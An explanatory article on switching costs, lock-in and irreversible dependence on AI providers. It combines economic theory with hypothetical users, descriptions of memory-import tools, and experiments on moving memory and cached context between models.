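# Switching costs and irreversible dependence on AI providers

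## What it means to depend on an AI provider

A person or firm depends on an AI provider when it would lose something that matters by leaving. The provider is the company that runs an AI system and gives people access to it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, Google with Gemini and Anthropic with Claude. Economists have studied similar ties between customers and their banks, airlines and software makers for decades, under the names "switching costs" and "lock-in". An AI assistant also does work that people used to do themselves, so a customer who leaves must find either another assistant or somebody to do the work. Stored memory, connections to other software and habit all build up with use, and together they could make leaving impractical.

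A hypothetical history teacher has used the same assistant most evenings for a year. She plans lessons with it, drafts letters to parents, and has talked through her father's move into a care home. Her account holds several hundred conversations and the files she uploaded. The service also keeps notes on her: the exam board she teaches to, the reading age of her classes, and her dislike of bullet points. If she left, she would lose a year of drafts unless she copied them out, and a new assistant would have none of the notes. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) describes the same build-up of history, preferences and files among users generally, and counts it as a switching cost. The teacher would also lose a habit, but she planned lessons for twelve years before she had an assistant and could do so again, though it would take up some of her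 evenings.

A travel insurer, also hypothetical, put an AI system into its claims department a year ago. The system reads each claim, looks up the policy, writes to the customer for missing receipts and proposes a decision. It pays small claims on its own. The firm spent four months on security checks before the launch, and its staff have rewritten the system's instructions many times since. The system now handles twice as many claims as the department did before. Thirty of the firm's forty-five claims handlers have retired or moved to other jobs, and the firm has not replaced them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes customers in much this position, whose data, workflows, security processes and staff skills have come to fit one company's products. Changing provider would take the insurer a technical project of some months. To go back to handling claims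 by hand at the present volume, it would need about ninety handlers, and it has fifteen left.

### Models, APIs and agents

An AI model is a trained program that takes in text, images or other input and produces an answer, a prediction or a classification. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the AI system, which combines one or more models with whatever makes them usable, such as a chat window. Most of what the teacher would miss if she left her provider is in the software around the model. Her notes, for example, would still be there if the provider replaced the model overnight.

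The insurer's software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), not a chat window. An API is a fixed set of rules by which one program sends requests to another and gets answers back. The insurer's claims system is an agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools and takes actions towards a goal with little or no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) identifies this ability to act as what separates agents from earlier AI that only generated text or images. This ability changes what dependence involves. When an assistant only answers questions, the person who asked still does the job, but an agent that pays claims carries out a step in the firm's procedure, and that step stops if the agent does.

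Firms do not always deal directly with the maker of the model. The insurer could have bought finished claims software from a vendor that runs it on another company's model. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) treats dependence on the application vendor and dependence on the model's maker as separate, and rates the first as tighter, because a firm that writes its own software on top of a rented model keeps the code and can switch it to a different model later.

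### Switching cost, lock-in and irreversible dependence

A switching cost is everything a user must spend or lose to move from one provider to another, in money, time, quality or risk. In economics, according to Klemperer (2005) in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, it arises when a customer has made an investment specific to its current seller and would have to make it again for a new one. Such investments include learning a software package, or the year the teacher spent correcting her assistant until its drafts sounded like her. *Switching Costs and Lock-in*, Nautilus Institute's digest of work by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, also counts the costs that the new supplier bears. For example, a rival that wants the insurer's business might well send its own engineers to do the move.

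A user is locked in when switching providers would cost more than the user expects to gain from it, so the user stays with a provider it would not choose afresh. A large switching cost is not enough to lock a user in, although writers on the subject often use "lock-in" for any such cost. Suppose the insurer also uses its provider's model to translate hospital bills from abroad. Moving that task to a competitor would take an engineer three weeks, say £6,000, and would save the firm £2,000 a month. The savings would cover the cost in three months, so the firm should switch.

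Moving the claims system would cost the insurer £400,000. It now thinks a rival is better, but the rival would be worth perhaps £250,000 more to it over the years of use it expects. So the insurer stays, although it would pick the rival if it were starting today. This is lock-in, though economic theory has a more careful version of the calculation. The dependence is still reversible, because the insurer has £400,000 and would spend it if its provider doubled the price. But the provider can make smaller price increases, or let the service get somewhat worse, without losing the customer. Economists call it hold-up when a provider does this.

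Staying with a provider does not by itself show that a user is locked in. The teacher may keep her assistant because she thinks it is the best one and would choose it again even with an empty account. In that case she has switching costs but no lock-in. The effect of past use itself on present choice is called state dependence, and a record of who stayed is not enough to distinguish it from a lasting preference for the product.

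A user is irreversibly dependent on a provider if it could not leave at any cost it could bear, in the time it would have. This is a much higher bar than lock-in, which Farrell and Klemperer (2007) remark in passing is "seldom absolute" in *Coordination and Lock-In*, their survey of the economics. Leaving has to fit both the user's budget and its deadline, and it may fit only one. With a year's warning, the insurer could move its claims system. With two weeks' warning, it could not get a replacement through its security checks at any price, and customers would go unpaid. The same firm with the same software is locked in if it has a year and irreversibly dependent if it has two weeks, so a claim that a firm "cannot leave" is incomplete unless it specifies the time available.

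Users often do not choose when they stop using an AI provider. A forced exit, meaning one the user did not choose, can result from a ban, an order, an outage or the retirement of a model. Under Article 42 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (EUR-Lex), supervisors may as a last resort require financial firms to suspend their use of a critical technology supplier or end the contract. They must give the firms the time they need to carry out their exit plans.

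### Switching and withdrawal

Leaving an AI provider can mean either switching, which moves a task to another AI provider, or withdrawal, which moves it to people or ordinary software.

For the insurer, switching is a project with a budget and an end date. To withdraw, it would have to hire and train about seventy-five claims handlers while claims kept arriving at twice the old rate. If it cannot pay for that, or its customers would not wait, withdrawal is impossible in practice. The teacher is nearly in the reverse position. Changing assistants would mean rebuilding a year of notes and preferences, but planning lessons herself would require no transfer, and she knows how to do it, though she might dislike it.

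A user such as the insurer can therefore be irreversibly dependent on AI without being irreversibly dependent on any one provider. A user is stuck with a particular provider only if it can neither switch to another nor take the work back.

European law makes a similar division but draws the lines differently. Article 28 of the same act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Managing of ICT third-party risk*, requires financial firms to have plans for moving a contracted technology service to alternative providers or bringing it back in-house. The EU's Data Act, as summarized by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, entitles customers of data-processing services, after at most two months' notice, to move to another provider, move to their own equipment, or erase their data. In these rules, "in-house" refers to who runs the service. If the insurer downloaded an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters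 anybody can copy, and ran it on its own servers, it would have left its provider and very likely satisfied the regulator. But it would only have switched providers, becoming its own, so every claim would still go through AI and the missing handlers would not be replaced.

### What builds up with use

Most of the expense of either exit comes from things the user has accumulated along the way. There are seven of them.

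- Stored records and chat logs are the past conversations, uploaded files and outputs. For the insurer they include the trail behind each decision, which an auditor or a court may want years later.
- Memory is what the service stores about a user across conversations and applies to later answers. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) lists what a user faces without it, from re-teaching preferences to a "blank slate", and adds that the loss is psychological as well as functional for people who have confided in an assistant.
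- Prompts are the written instructions a model receives, and a firm may spend months wording one until a particular model follows it reliably. With them go the tests that check them, usually past cases with known right answers, which staff rerun after every change.
- Tool connections and agents join the AI system to the firm's databases, e-mail and payment software. Each working connection, or integration, has its own permissions and its own assumptions about how the model will behave.
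- Fine-tuned models are models that have had further training on a firm's own data, such as ten years of claims decisions. The provider often hosts the result, so that the firm holds the data and not the model.
- Security approvals and contracts are the reviews, privacy assessments and negotiated terms that let a firm use a provider at all. A new provider generally has to go through them from the beginning.
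- Staff habits and skills cover what people have learned about working with one assistant, and also what they can still do without any. Handing mental work to an outside system to spare one's own effort is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls cognitive offloading.

These matter differently depending on whether a firm switches or withdraws. A firm that switches would like to move all seven, and engineers can test how well each one moves. A firm that withdraws can discard the memory and the fine-tuned model, but it still needs its records and, above all, people who can do the job. It may also want to keep its prompts. After a year of revision, the insurer's instructions to its agent may be its best written account of how to decide a claim, and new handlers would want to read them.

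*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) draws another distinction among such costs, between the labour of migration and the coordination that holds an arrangement in place. Extra workers or AI agents can speed up labour such as converting records and testing connections, but they help much less with coordination, such as getting three departments, an auditor and a list of partner hospitals to change their procedures in the same month.

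### Portability, interoperability and multi-homing

Remedies for lock-in include data portability and interoperability. Data portability is the ability, or the legal right, to take one's data out in a usable form and give it to another service. The teacher relies on portability if she downloads a year of conversations and uploads them to a rival assistant. It helps her only when she moves, and only as far as the new service can use the data. Interoperability is the ability of different firms' systems to work together through common interfaces. For example, both assistants could read the same store of notes, so she would never have to move it.

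Multi-homing means using several competing providers at the same time. Zou distinguishes people who have only tried a second assistant from people who regularly send different tasks to different assistants. This distinction is useful because opening a rival's app once or twice gives very little protection against dependence on one provider. A teacher who writes her lesson plans with one assistant and her letters with another, however, has a second account that already holds her files and preferences.

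Firms can do the same thing through a model gateway, a service that connects to many providers' models and lets firms switch between them by changing a setting. The insurer's staff would still have to rerun their tests on the new model and check who owns the machines it runs on, because, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out, models that look like alternatives may depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier. If two providers use the same cloud, one outage can take down both.

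## What economic theory says about lock-in and irreversibility

Economists have a well-developed theory of how sellers treat customers who would find it expensive to leave. They have written much less about customers who cannot leave at all, and most of that comes from research on irreversible decisions.

### Bargains first, higher prices later

Paul Klemperer set out the standard model of switching costs in 1987, and Farrell and Klemperer give a simple form of it in their survey. Two identical firms sell the same service over two periods to one customer, who needs it in both. Neither firm can commit in the first period to a price for the second. After the first purchase, switching firms would cost the customer s.

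Suppose the service costs either firm $100 a period to supply, and s is $30. In the second period, the firm without the customer will charge as little as $100. Switching to it would cost the customer another $30, so the current supplier can charge just under $130 and keep the business. Both firms know in advance that whichever wins the customer will make $30 later, so in the first period they bid the price down to $70. The customer pays $70 and then $130, for a total of $200, the same as if switching were free.

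In this model, a high second-period price therefore does not prove that the customer has lost anything, because the customer already received compensation through a lower first-period price. This holds even if the customer did not foresee the increase, since two far-sighted firms will still bid the first-period price down.

Farrell and Klemperer point out that early discounts can easily fail to compensate customers for higher prices after lock-in. Firms may spend their expected profit on advertising and sales staff instead of discounts. A very low opening price may attract people who take the offer and then leave. Low prices now and high prices later also lead customers to buy too much at first and too little afterwards. For example, a company on an introductory rate for an AI model may build far more on it than it would have at the later price. A supplier can also profit by letting quality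 slip, which a contract that fixes only the price will not prevent.

### Whether switching costs raise or lower prices

In the two-period model, the supplier knows which customers are captive and charges them accordingly. This fits a large firm negotiating its own contract. But a provider with one public price list has opposing incentives to raise the price because existing customers will tolerate it (harvesting) and to lower it because each new customer will be worth something later (investing).

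Farrell and Klemperer expect that, on balance, firms will charge captive customers high prices ("harvesting") rather than cut prices to attract new ones. A firm with many captive customers would rather profit from them than compete for new ones, which lets its smaller rivals charge more too. Customers who know they will be locked in give little weight to a discount that may end next year, but a price cut they believe is permanent attracts them more than it would if they could switch freely.

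*Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2006) disputed the general view that switching costs raise prices. In its model, products differ, customers sometimes switch despite the cost, and there is no final period in which firms have nothing left to do but harvest locked-in customers. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi could not solve the model with a formula, so they computed the prices numerically. As the switching cost rose from zero, the average price first fell and then climbed. In one illustration, the customer stayed with the same product 77% of the time, and the average price was still lower than with free switching. It rose above the free-switching level only when the switching cost was about a third higher.

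In *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (2009), Dubé and colleagues examined which part of the curve mattered in practice. They used records of people buying orange juice and margarine to estimate switching costs, which ranged from 15 to 60% of the purchase price. In simulations with costs of that size, prices were up to 18% lower than without switching costs. Simulated prices did not rise even when switching cost about as much as the product.

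Cabral (2009), in *Commentaries and Rejoinder*, explained why small switching costs can lower average prices. The customer's current supplier raises its price a little, and the challenger lowers its own by the same amount. If each is about equally likely to make the sale, these two changes leave the average price unchanged. But switching costs also give both firms a reason to value a customer for later sales, so both cut their prices slightly. The argument requires the switching cost to be small and the firms to be similar. If the current supplier makes nearly all the sales, for example because its product is much better, most customers pay the higher price. Cabral found that large switching costs raise prices above what they would be without any.

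When Dubé and colleagues made the firms in their model short-sighted, so that none invested in future business, prices always rose with switching costs. Prices also rose when the products were identical. Cabral (2016), in *Dynamic Pricing in Customer Markets with Switching Costs*, concluded that switching costs make a competitive market more competitive and an uncompetitive one less so. Fabra and Garcia, in *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs*, think switching costs should worry policymakers only in concentrated markets. In the model in *Re-examining the effects of switching costs*, switching costs lower long-run prices unless consumers are much more patient than firms. *Switching Beers?*, a study of beer brands, reports the same fall and rise in prices as the simulations of juice and margarine.

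The two views are therefore less opposed than they look, and each applies to different AI users. The history teacher has several comparable assistants to choose from, and by moving she would lose some notes and an evening or two. She is in the range where providers may well compete harder for her because she tends to stay. The travel insurer would face months of engineering and security checks, and it negotiates its price individually. It is in the other range, so the evidence from groceries gives it no reason to expect the same benefit.

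### Hold-up

In 1975, the economist Oliver Williamson described how many suppliers compete for a firm's business before it signs a contract, but the winner "thereafter enjoys an advantage over rival suppliers" because it controls assets specific to the deal (quoted in Farrell and Klemperer). Williamson called this shift the fundamental transformation.

Most of the insurer's investment in its claims system, including its instructions and security approvals, is specific in this way. It would be worth much less with another provider, and at renewal the current provider can demand a share of the difference, as some sellers of enterprise software have done. A customer that expects hold-up will also invest less in the first place. It may avoid the provider's own tools and write plainer instructions that any model could follow, and so get less out of the system from the start.

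Farrell and Klemperer note that a customer can still sensibly accept that hold-up will happen and take payment for it in advance. That works only if the parties can shift money between periods without distorting anything else. A long contract helps with price but less with the model's behaviour, because the provider may update the model several times before the contract ends, and neither side can specify now what a good answer will be then.

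### Path dependence

Path dependence concerns how a customer became attached to a particular supplier, which happens before hold-up can begin. An outcome is path-dependent if it depends not only on which option is best but also on the order of earlier events, including small accidents.

Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled two technologies, A and B, that each become more useful as more people adopt them. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and half naturally prefer A and half B. Suppose this preference is worth ten points and each earlier adopter adds one point to a technology. At first everyone picks their favourite, but once a chance run of A-lovers puts A more than ten adopters ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and B never gets another buyer. Arthur showed that one technology is bound to pull ahead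 in this way, that nobody can predict which, and that it may be the worse one in the long run.

Paul David (1985) argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that the QWERTY keyboard suited the typewriters of the 1870s, which tended to jam, and outlived them because typists had learned it. Altering a machine was cheap and retraining a typist was expensive, so manufacturers kept building machines for people who already knew QWERTY. A firm whose staff have spent two years learning one AI assistant's quirks is in a similar position, even if its engineers could change the software in a week.

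In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the US Navy trials that David had relied on to show that a rival keyboard layout, Dvorak, was much faster than QWERTY. They judged the trials badly designed, and a government test in 1956 had found no case for retraining typists. They also challenged the theory, arguing that if a better option is worth more than the cost of changing, somebody can profit by organising the change.

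In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995) they separated three degrees of path dependence:

- In the first degree, an early choice persists and does no harm. A firm picks one of two equally good providers and stays with it.
- In the second degree, the choice turns out badly, but it was reasonable on what the firm knew, and reversing it would now cost more than it would bring.
- In the third degree, people could have had a better outcome, knew it or could have known it, and failed to take it although it was worth the cost.

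Liebowitz and Margolis thought that only third-degree path dependence is an economic failure, and that nobody had shown it to be common. In third-degree cases, people knew of a better option and could have chosen it. By this standard, most lock-in to AI providers would be second-degree, because a firm that chose the best model in 2025 could not have known that a better one would appear by 2027.

Their argument is weaker where the supplier sets the switching costs. Remington could not make it easier for typists to unlearn QWERTY, but an AI provider can make it easier for customers to take a year of conversations elsewhere. If the provider could do this cheaply and does not, the loss was avoidable even though the customer did nothing wrong.

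### When leaving stops paying

A hypothetical American retailer uses one provider's model to answer customer e-mails. A rival's model would do the job equally well for $200,000 less a year, and the retailer expects to use it for three years after switching. At a discount rate of 10%, which accounts for money being worth less the later it comes, the yearly savings are worth about $182,000, $165,000 and $150,000 today, or roughly $497,000 in total.

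Moving to the rival now would cost the retailer $400,000 and leave it $97,000 better off overall. But each month of use adds instructions, connections and habits that the retailer would have to rebuild, which raises the switching cost by $10,000. After about ten months, switching would cost more than it saves, even though the rival is still just as cheap.

| Months from now | Switching cost | Gain from moving | Most the provider can charge above the rival, per year |
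|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400,000 | $97,000 | $161,000 |
| 10 | $500,000 | –$3,000 | $201,000 |
| 20 | $600,000 | –$103,000 | $241,000 |

The last column is the switching cost spread over three years at 10%. At a switching cost of $600,000, the provider can charge about $241,000 a year more than the rival before the retailer leaves. It already charges $200,000 more, so it could raise its price by about another $41,000 a year.

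These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the retailer's need for the service ended on a fixed date three years from now, waiting would also reduce the savings from leaving, and after about five months leaving would no longer be worth the cost. If the rival offered $200,000 towards the move in the twentieth month, the most the provider could add would drop back to $161,000.

How long a rival expects to keep the customer matters even more. Dubé and colleagues model a case with identical products in which a rival can subsidise the move and expects to keep the customer for good. The most that a supplier can then add to its price is (1 − β) × s, where s is the switching cost and β is the value today of a dollar due next year, here about 91 cents. For a switching cost of $600,000, that is about $55,000 a year. A provider facing a patient and well-funded rival therefore has less than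 a quarter of the pricing power shown in the table.

### Why firms put off leaving

The retailer's calculation leaves out uncertainty about the saving. Suppose the retailer will learn in six months which of two equally likely outcomes will occur. Either its provider will match the rival's price and the saving will vanish, or the rival's price advantage will grow and the saving will double to $400,000 a year. The expected saving is still $200,000 a year, so moving today is still worth $97,000 on average.

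If the retailer waits, the switching cost rises to $460,000, but the retailer pays that only if the rival has pulled ahead, in which case moving gains it about $535,000. Half of that, discounted for six months, is $255,000. Waiting is much better, because moving today wastes $400,000 whenever the provider would have matched the price. If there were nothing to learn by waiting, the delay would only cut the gain from $97,000 to $36,000.

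*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) gives a general model of a firm that must sink money to enter a market, and again to leave it, while the price moves unpredictably. The firm enters only when the price is well above its costs. Once in, it stays even when the price has fallen well below them, since the price may recover and the firm would have to pay to re-enter. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that the behaviour continues after the original reason for it has gone.

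How far this applies to AI depends on how much of the cost is sunk. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish between learning costs, which a user incurs once for each product, and transactional switching costs, which recur with every move. For example, staff who have learned two AI assistants can return to the earlier one with little effort, but their employer has to redo any security review that has lapsed.

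Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) had earlier made a corresponding argument about decisions to start something. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considers a wild area that could be built on but never restored. If people will know more later about the land's value, they should be more reluctant to build than today's average estimate suggests, because building removes the chance to act on the new knowledge. The insurer faces this kind of choice each time a claims handler retires. Not replacing one saves a salary but also reduces the firm's ability to reverse its decision to use AI.

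These arguments imply that a cautious firm has good reason to delay relying on AI and, once it does rely on it, equally good reason to delay leaving. In Dixit's model the exit cost stays fixed while a firm waits, but the cost of leaving an AI provider can rise. The retailer can wait six months for news, find the news unclear, wait another six, and discover that the original saving no longer justifies moving, even though each decision to wait was sensible.

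### From lock-in to irreversible dependence

In the twentieth month, the retailer is locked in, but its dependence is still reversible. It could switch, though it will not spend $600,000 to save $200,000 a year. If the provider raised its price enough to make the savings $300,000 a year, they would be worth $746,000 and the retailer would leave. Dependence is irreversible only if no price increase would make the customer leave.

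In the two-period model, the supplier's price cannot exceed the rival's price plus the switching cost, or the customer's reservation price, which is the most the customer would pay before doing without the service. Simple versions of the model assume that the reservation price is too high to matter. With AI it matters a good deal, because the usual alternative to paying is to have people do the work, so this limit is roughly the cost of withdrawal. Suppose the retailer could have people answer the e-mails for $500,000 a year more than the rival charges, hiring included. Then the provider can never charge more than $500,000 a year above the rival's price, however large the switching cost grows. If the switching cost grows by $10,000 a month, it would take about seven years to reach $1.24 million, at which point the $500,000 limit would become the lower of the two.

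*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models this second ceiling. Firms in a small country buy AI from a foreign monopolist, and adopting it displaces workers. The highest usage fee the monopolist can charge depends on what those workers could earn elsewhere, and it typically charges that maximum. In the model, the displaced workers can still do the job. If the retailer's former staff have moved on and nobody left knows the work, withdrawing from AI costs far more than any wage, so the ceiling gives the retailer less protection just as it comes to need it.

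Lock-in becomes irreversible dependence under three further conditions. The firm may have no tolerable alternative, because every other model is too poor for the job, off limits by law, or sold by a provider that won't serve the firm. The firm may have lost the capacity to do the work itself. Or it may have too little time, as the insurer would with two weeks' notice.

Of these, only a shortage of time is enough on its own, because it can rule out both exits at once. An ordinary shortage of cash can have the same effect, since a firm that cannot raise the $600,000 cannot make a move that would pay for itself within three years.

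Most switching-cost models cannot represent irreversible dependence, because they assume that a willing rival is always available and that customers can switch instantly. Others, such as Alan Beggs and Paul Klemperer's widely used 1992 model, assume that switching costs are infinite. That is enough to study prices, but it does not explain how dependence becomes irreversible.

### Whether a provider will offer portability

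It also matters who sets the switching cost. In *Beyond Provenance*, Chen, Qin and Lin (2026) examine this for the memory that an AI service builds up about a person. In their model, the platform can license the memory to outside buyers. Copying it costs nothing, but it becomes outdated as the person's preferences change, and keeping it accurate takes both the person's corrections and the platform's engineering.

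The model's assumptions favor the market. All records of where a memory came from are genuine, and in the main version the person and the platform both know how buyers will use it. There is only one platform, and neither it nor the person can write a contract that depends on the other's effort. The harm to the person grows in proportion to the memory's accuracy and to how widely the platform licenses it.

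Chen and colleagues show that such a platform will not offer portability voluntarily. Its revenue depends on the quality of the memory and the number of buyers, and portability changes neither. Portability only improves the person's alternatives, which raises what the platform must pay to keep that person. Making the person the memory's legal owner would not help, because an owner who cannot move the memory is in no better position than before.

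The result assumes that portability does not affect revenue. If people shared more with a service because they knew they could leave, or chose it for that reason, portability would raise revenue and the proof would fail. The model also includes no rival service that such people could choose instead.

Chen and colleagues also see a downside to portability. In their model, wider use of a memory can leave less of it in the long run, because the person bears some harm from each use and so has less reason to keep correcting it. Portability mandates backfire in some other models too. Chen and colleagues tested their result in a simulated economy with no real users, where their formula correctly predicted the direction of change at about 86% of the points they checked. They accept that the effect disappears if users contribute almost nothing to keeping their memories accurate.

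Another of their results is more encouraging for users who want to leave. A memory distilled from a person's history can never be more useful for a decision than the full history. So in principle, a user who can export all their past conversations loses nothing, because a new provider could distil them again. This limit does not hold if the service also fills gaps with information about similar people, and those additions would stay with the old provider.

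Chen and colleagues leave open whether competition would produce portability without a mandate, and propose studying this next. They doubt that competition would force every platform to offer portability, because low portability benefits all established platforms. Older work by Farrell and Klemperer gives this doubt some support, concluding that firms probably choose incompatibility too often because it tends to be more profitable, especially for dominant firms. A newcomer with no customers to lose has a strong incentive to build a tool that imports users' memories from other services, but the tool can import only what the established service releases.

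## Tests of what can be moved between AI systems

Many writers on AI assistants now regard memory as the main barrier to leaving one. In *The Memory Wars*, Brcic (2025) called it "the most potent lock-in mechanism so far created", arguing that an assistant becomes more useful the longer someone uses it, and that its knowledge of them becomes harder to move as it grows. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* similarly argues that, for digital services in general, knowing each user over a long period is starting to matter more than the number of users.

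Brcic argues this from personal experience with one assistant and an analogy with business software, without measuring it. The paper lists measurements that could test it, including the productivity users lose by moving, the time a new assistant needs to perform as well as the old one, and the effect of memory on whether users stay. Nobody seems to have published these measurements for a commercial assistant, but researchers have run many tests on the separate parts that a user might want to move.

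### How the memory import tools work

In March 2026 two providers offered tools to make this kind of move easier. On 1 March the programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic's import feature "is a prompt", which the user gives to the assistant they are leaving. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* sets out the steps:

1. The user copies Anthropic's prompt into the old assistant. The prompt requests every stored memory and anything else the assistant has learned from past conversations, including instructions about tone, personal details, current projects and corrections the user has made. It also instructs the assistant to keep the user's own words where possible, omit nothing, and state at the end whether any entries remain.
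2. The user copies the answer and pastes it into a box in Claude's settings.
3. Claude extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries, which the user can read and correct.

Google followed on 26 March with two tools for its Gemini assistant, announced in *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026). One works like Anthropic's, in which the user copies a prompt and pastes back the answer. The other imports whole conversations. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the user downloads an archive from ChatGPT or Claude and uploads it to Gemini as a ZIP file of up to 5 GB, with a limit of five files a day. The user can then search and continue the old chats in Gemini. Google excluded work and school accounts, and at first also users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It later brought the tools to the UK (*Gemini launches new personalisation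 features in the UK*).

Neither company's tool connects to the old service, so the user has to move the data manually. The old provider only has to let its assistant answer the prompt or let the user download an archive. European data-protection law also provides for direct transfers between companies, but the Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) describes these as a work in progress, with few exceptions. The Initiative, which promotes data portability, has also published a common format for exported conversations.

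### What an import leaves behind

The prompt produces the old assistant's account of what it remembers, which the user cannot check against the provider's records. The provider may not want to show some of those records. Willison quotes Mikhail Parakhin on the early memory feature of Microsoft's Bing, which was meant to let users see and edit their profiles. Users objected to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", and the team hid them.

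More information can be lost during the import itself. Anthropic designed Claude's memory to focus on work, and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to it. The history teacher's exam board and her dislike of bullet points would probably transfer, but what she had said about her father's care home could well be lost unless she added it by hand. Anthropic also describes importing as experimental and says that Claude may not always incorporate the imported memories.

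Even a complete list may have a different effect in another assistant, because assistants use memory differently. According to Willison, in 2025 ChatGPT put details from earlier conversations at the start of every new one, while the consumer version of Claude started without them and searched old chats when the user asked. A fact that shaped every answer in one system might be used only occasionally in the other.

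Some users would rather leave part of their chat history behind when they switch, but the tools give them little help. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) notes that people importing an archive cannot easily choose what to bring, so they may transfer conversations about a health scare along with their lesson plans. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models, according to its help page. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, has released a free program that scans an exported archive on the user's own computer, flags conversations that look sensitive, and lets the user remove them before uploading the rest. Users have to install the programming language Python to run it, which will put most people off.

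Published trials of the import tools have mostly tested the procedure. Tom's Guide's *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds* found the procedure surprisingly simple, but did not measure whether Claude then answered as well as ChatGPT had.

### Tests of inherited memory

Goyal and Ray (2026) came closest to a controlled test in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* They wrote 48 artificial histories and asked two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, 160 questions about each history. The answers were random codes, so a model could get them right only by using the history. Each model answered from memory it had built itself and from memory the other had built.

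They compared four ways of keeping a history. A model could condense it into notes or fill in a fixed form with entries such as "project A, deadline, Friday". The other two kept the original text, either as a full transcript that the model read in one go or as passages that a search program retrieved for each question. No model writes anything in these last two, so each has only one score per reading model.

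| Format of the memory | Llama, own memory | Llama, Qwen's memory | Qwen, own memory | Qwen, Llama's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 37.6% | 47.5% | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed form | 84.6% | 84.5% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Full transcript | 71.2% | – | 91.1% | – |
| Searched passages | 53.5% | – | 56.5% | – |

The fixed form moved between models almost without loss. Qwen lost 13 points when it inherited Llama's notes, while Llama gained 10 when it inherited Qwen's. Qwen took better notes. In a preliminary check, they kept about 86% of the facts needed, against 65% for Llama's. A user who switches services therefore carries over any flaws in the old service's notes, but if that service took good notes, they may be better than what the new one would have written.

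Goyal and Ray traced about 80% of the shortfall on notes to the writing stage, where facts were permanently lost. When a model rewrote inherited notes without the original history, it did not regain 90% of the accuracy it would have had with its own notes in any of the 48 cases. With the original history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about 76 cents. Llama never reached it because it hit its output limit before finishing.

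These results favour Google's archive import over either company's paste-in list, where the old assistant takes notes on the history and the new one takes notes on those notes. Both models answered better from the full transcript, or even from passages found by searching it, than from anyone's notes. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' theoretical result that a distilled memory cannot be more useful than the full history behind it. A departing user should download the whole archive, whatever else they do.

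The percentages are less reliable. The models were far weaker than those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, and the histories were short enough for a model to read in full. The questions tested facts but not tone, which was much of what the teacher corrected over her year. The fixed form also had an advantage because Goyal and Ray designed it around the kinds of events in their test histories.

Other experiments support the finding about structured memory. *From Experience to Strategy* (2025) tested structured memories built with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro by giving each to smaller Qwen models. Results differed only slightly between the two across seven sets of questions. *MIGRO* (2026) presents a memory system designed to outlast the model it was built with, and tests moving it from a small Qwen model to larger ones and to models from other families. On every model tested, it beat keyword search,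 a window of recent messages and no memory at all. The new models could also add to the inherited memory, and each avoided the 740 runs needed to build it from scratch.

In all these tests, the user controls the memory and can transfer all of it. The same is true of a firm that stores its agent's memory in its own database, but not of most people with a ChatGPT or Gemini account, because the provider keeps their memory in its own format.

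### What a warm cache is worth

A firm that calls a model through an API usually has to resend the whole conversation with every request. Providers bill by the token, a chunk of text somewhat shorter than a word, so long conversations would be very expensive at full price. Providers therefore cache text they have already processed and charge much less when a customer resends it. A cache that holds the text is called "warm". A new provider has processed none of the text, so its cache is "cold" and the customer pays full price.

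Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, measured how caching affects the cost of switching providers. They sent identical histories to an incumbent (DeepSeek's low-cost Flash model) and a rival (Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash) at three lengths, with twenty rounds at each. Every round began with a cold request to each provider, meaning one with nothing cached, followed by warm requests that repeated the same text and could use the cache. Providers match cached text in blocks, so a single marker at the start would not have prevented matches at the rival. Lu and colleagues therefore put a unique marker in every sentence. The billing records showed cached tokens in all 240 warm requests and none of the 120 cold ones.

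| Length of history | Rival's cold price against incumbent's warm price | Rival's cold price against incumbent's cold price |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 1,225% higher | 46.8% lower |
| 100,000 tokens | 2,412% higher | 44.3% lower |
| 200,000 tokens | 2,529% higher | 44.2% lower |

The two columns point in opposite directions because the incumbent charges only 2% of its list price for cached text. If its price for a cached token is 1 unit, its full price is 50. The rival's full price is about 20 units per token, but its software splits the same text into 1.38 times as many tokens, so it charges about 28 units for what the incumbent counts as one token. That is about 28 times the incumbent's cached price but about 45% less than its full price.

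The measured gap at 100,000 tokens was 25 times rather than 28 because the new question and the answer are charged at the full rate even in a warm request. These fixed charges make up a larger share of the cost of a short conversation, so the premium is smallest at 10,000 tokens.

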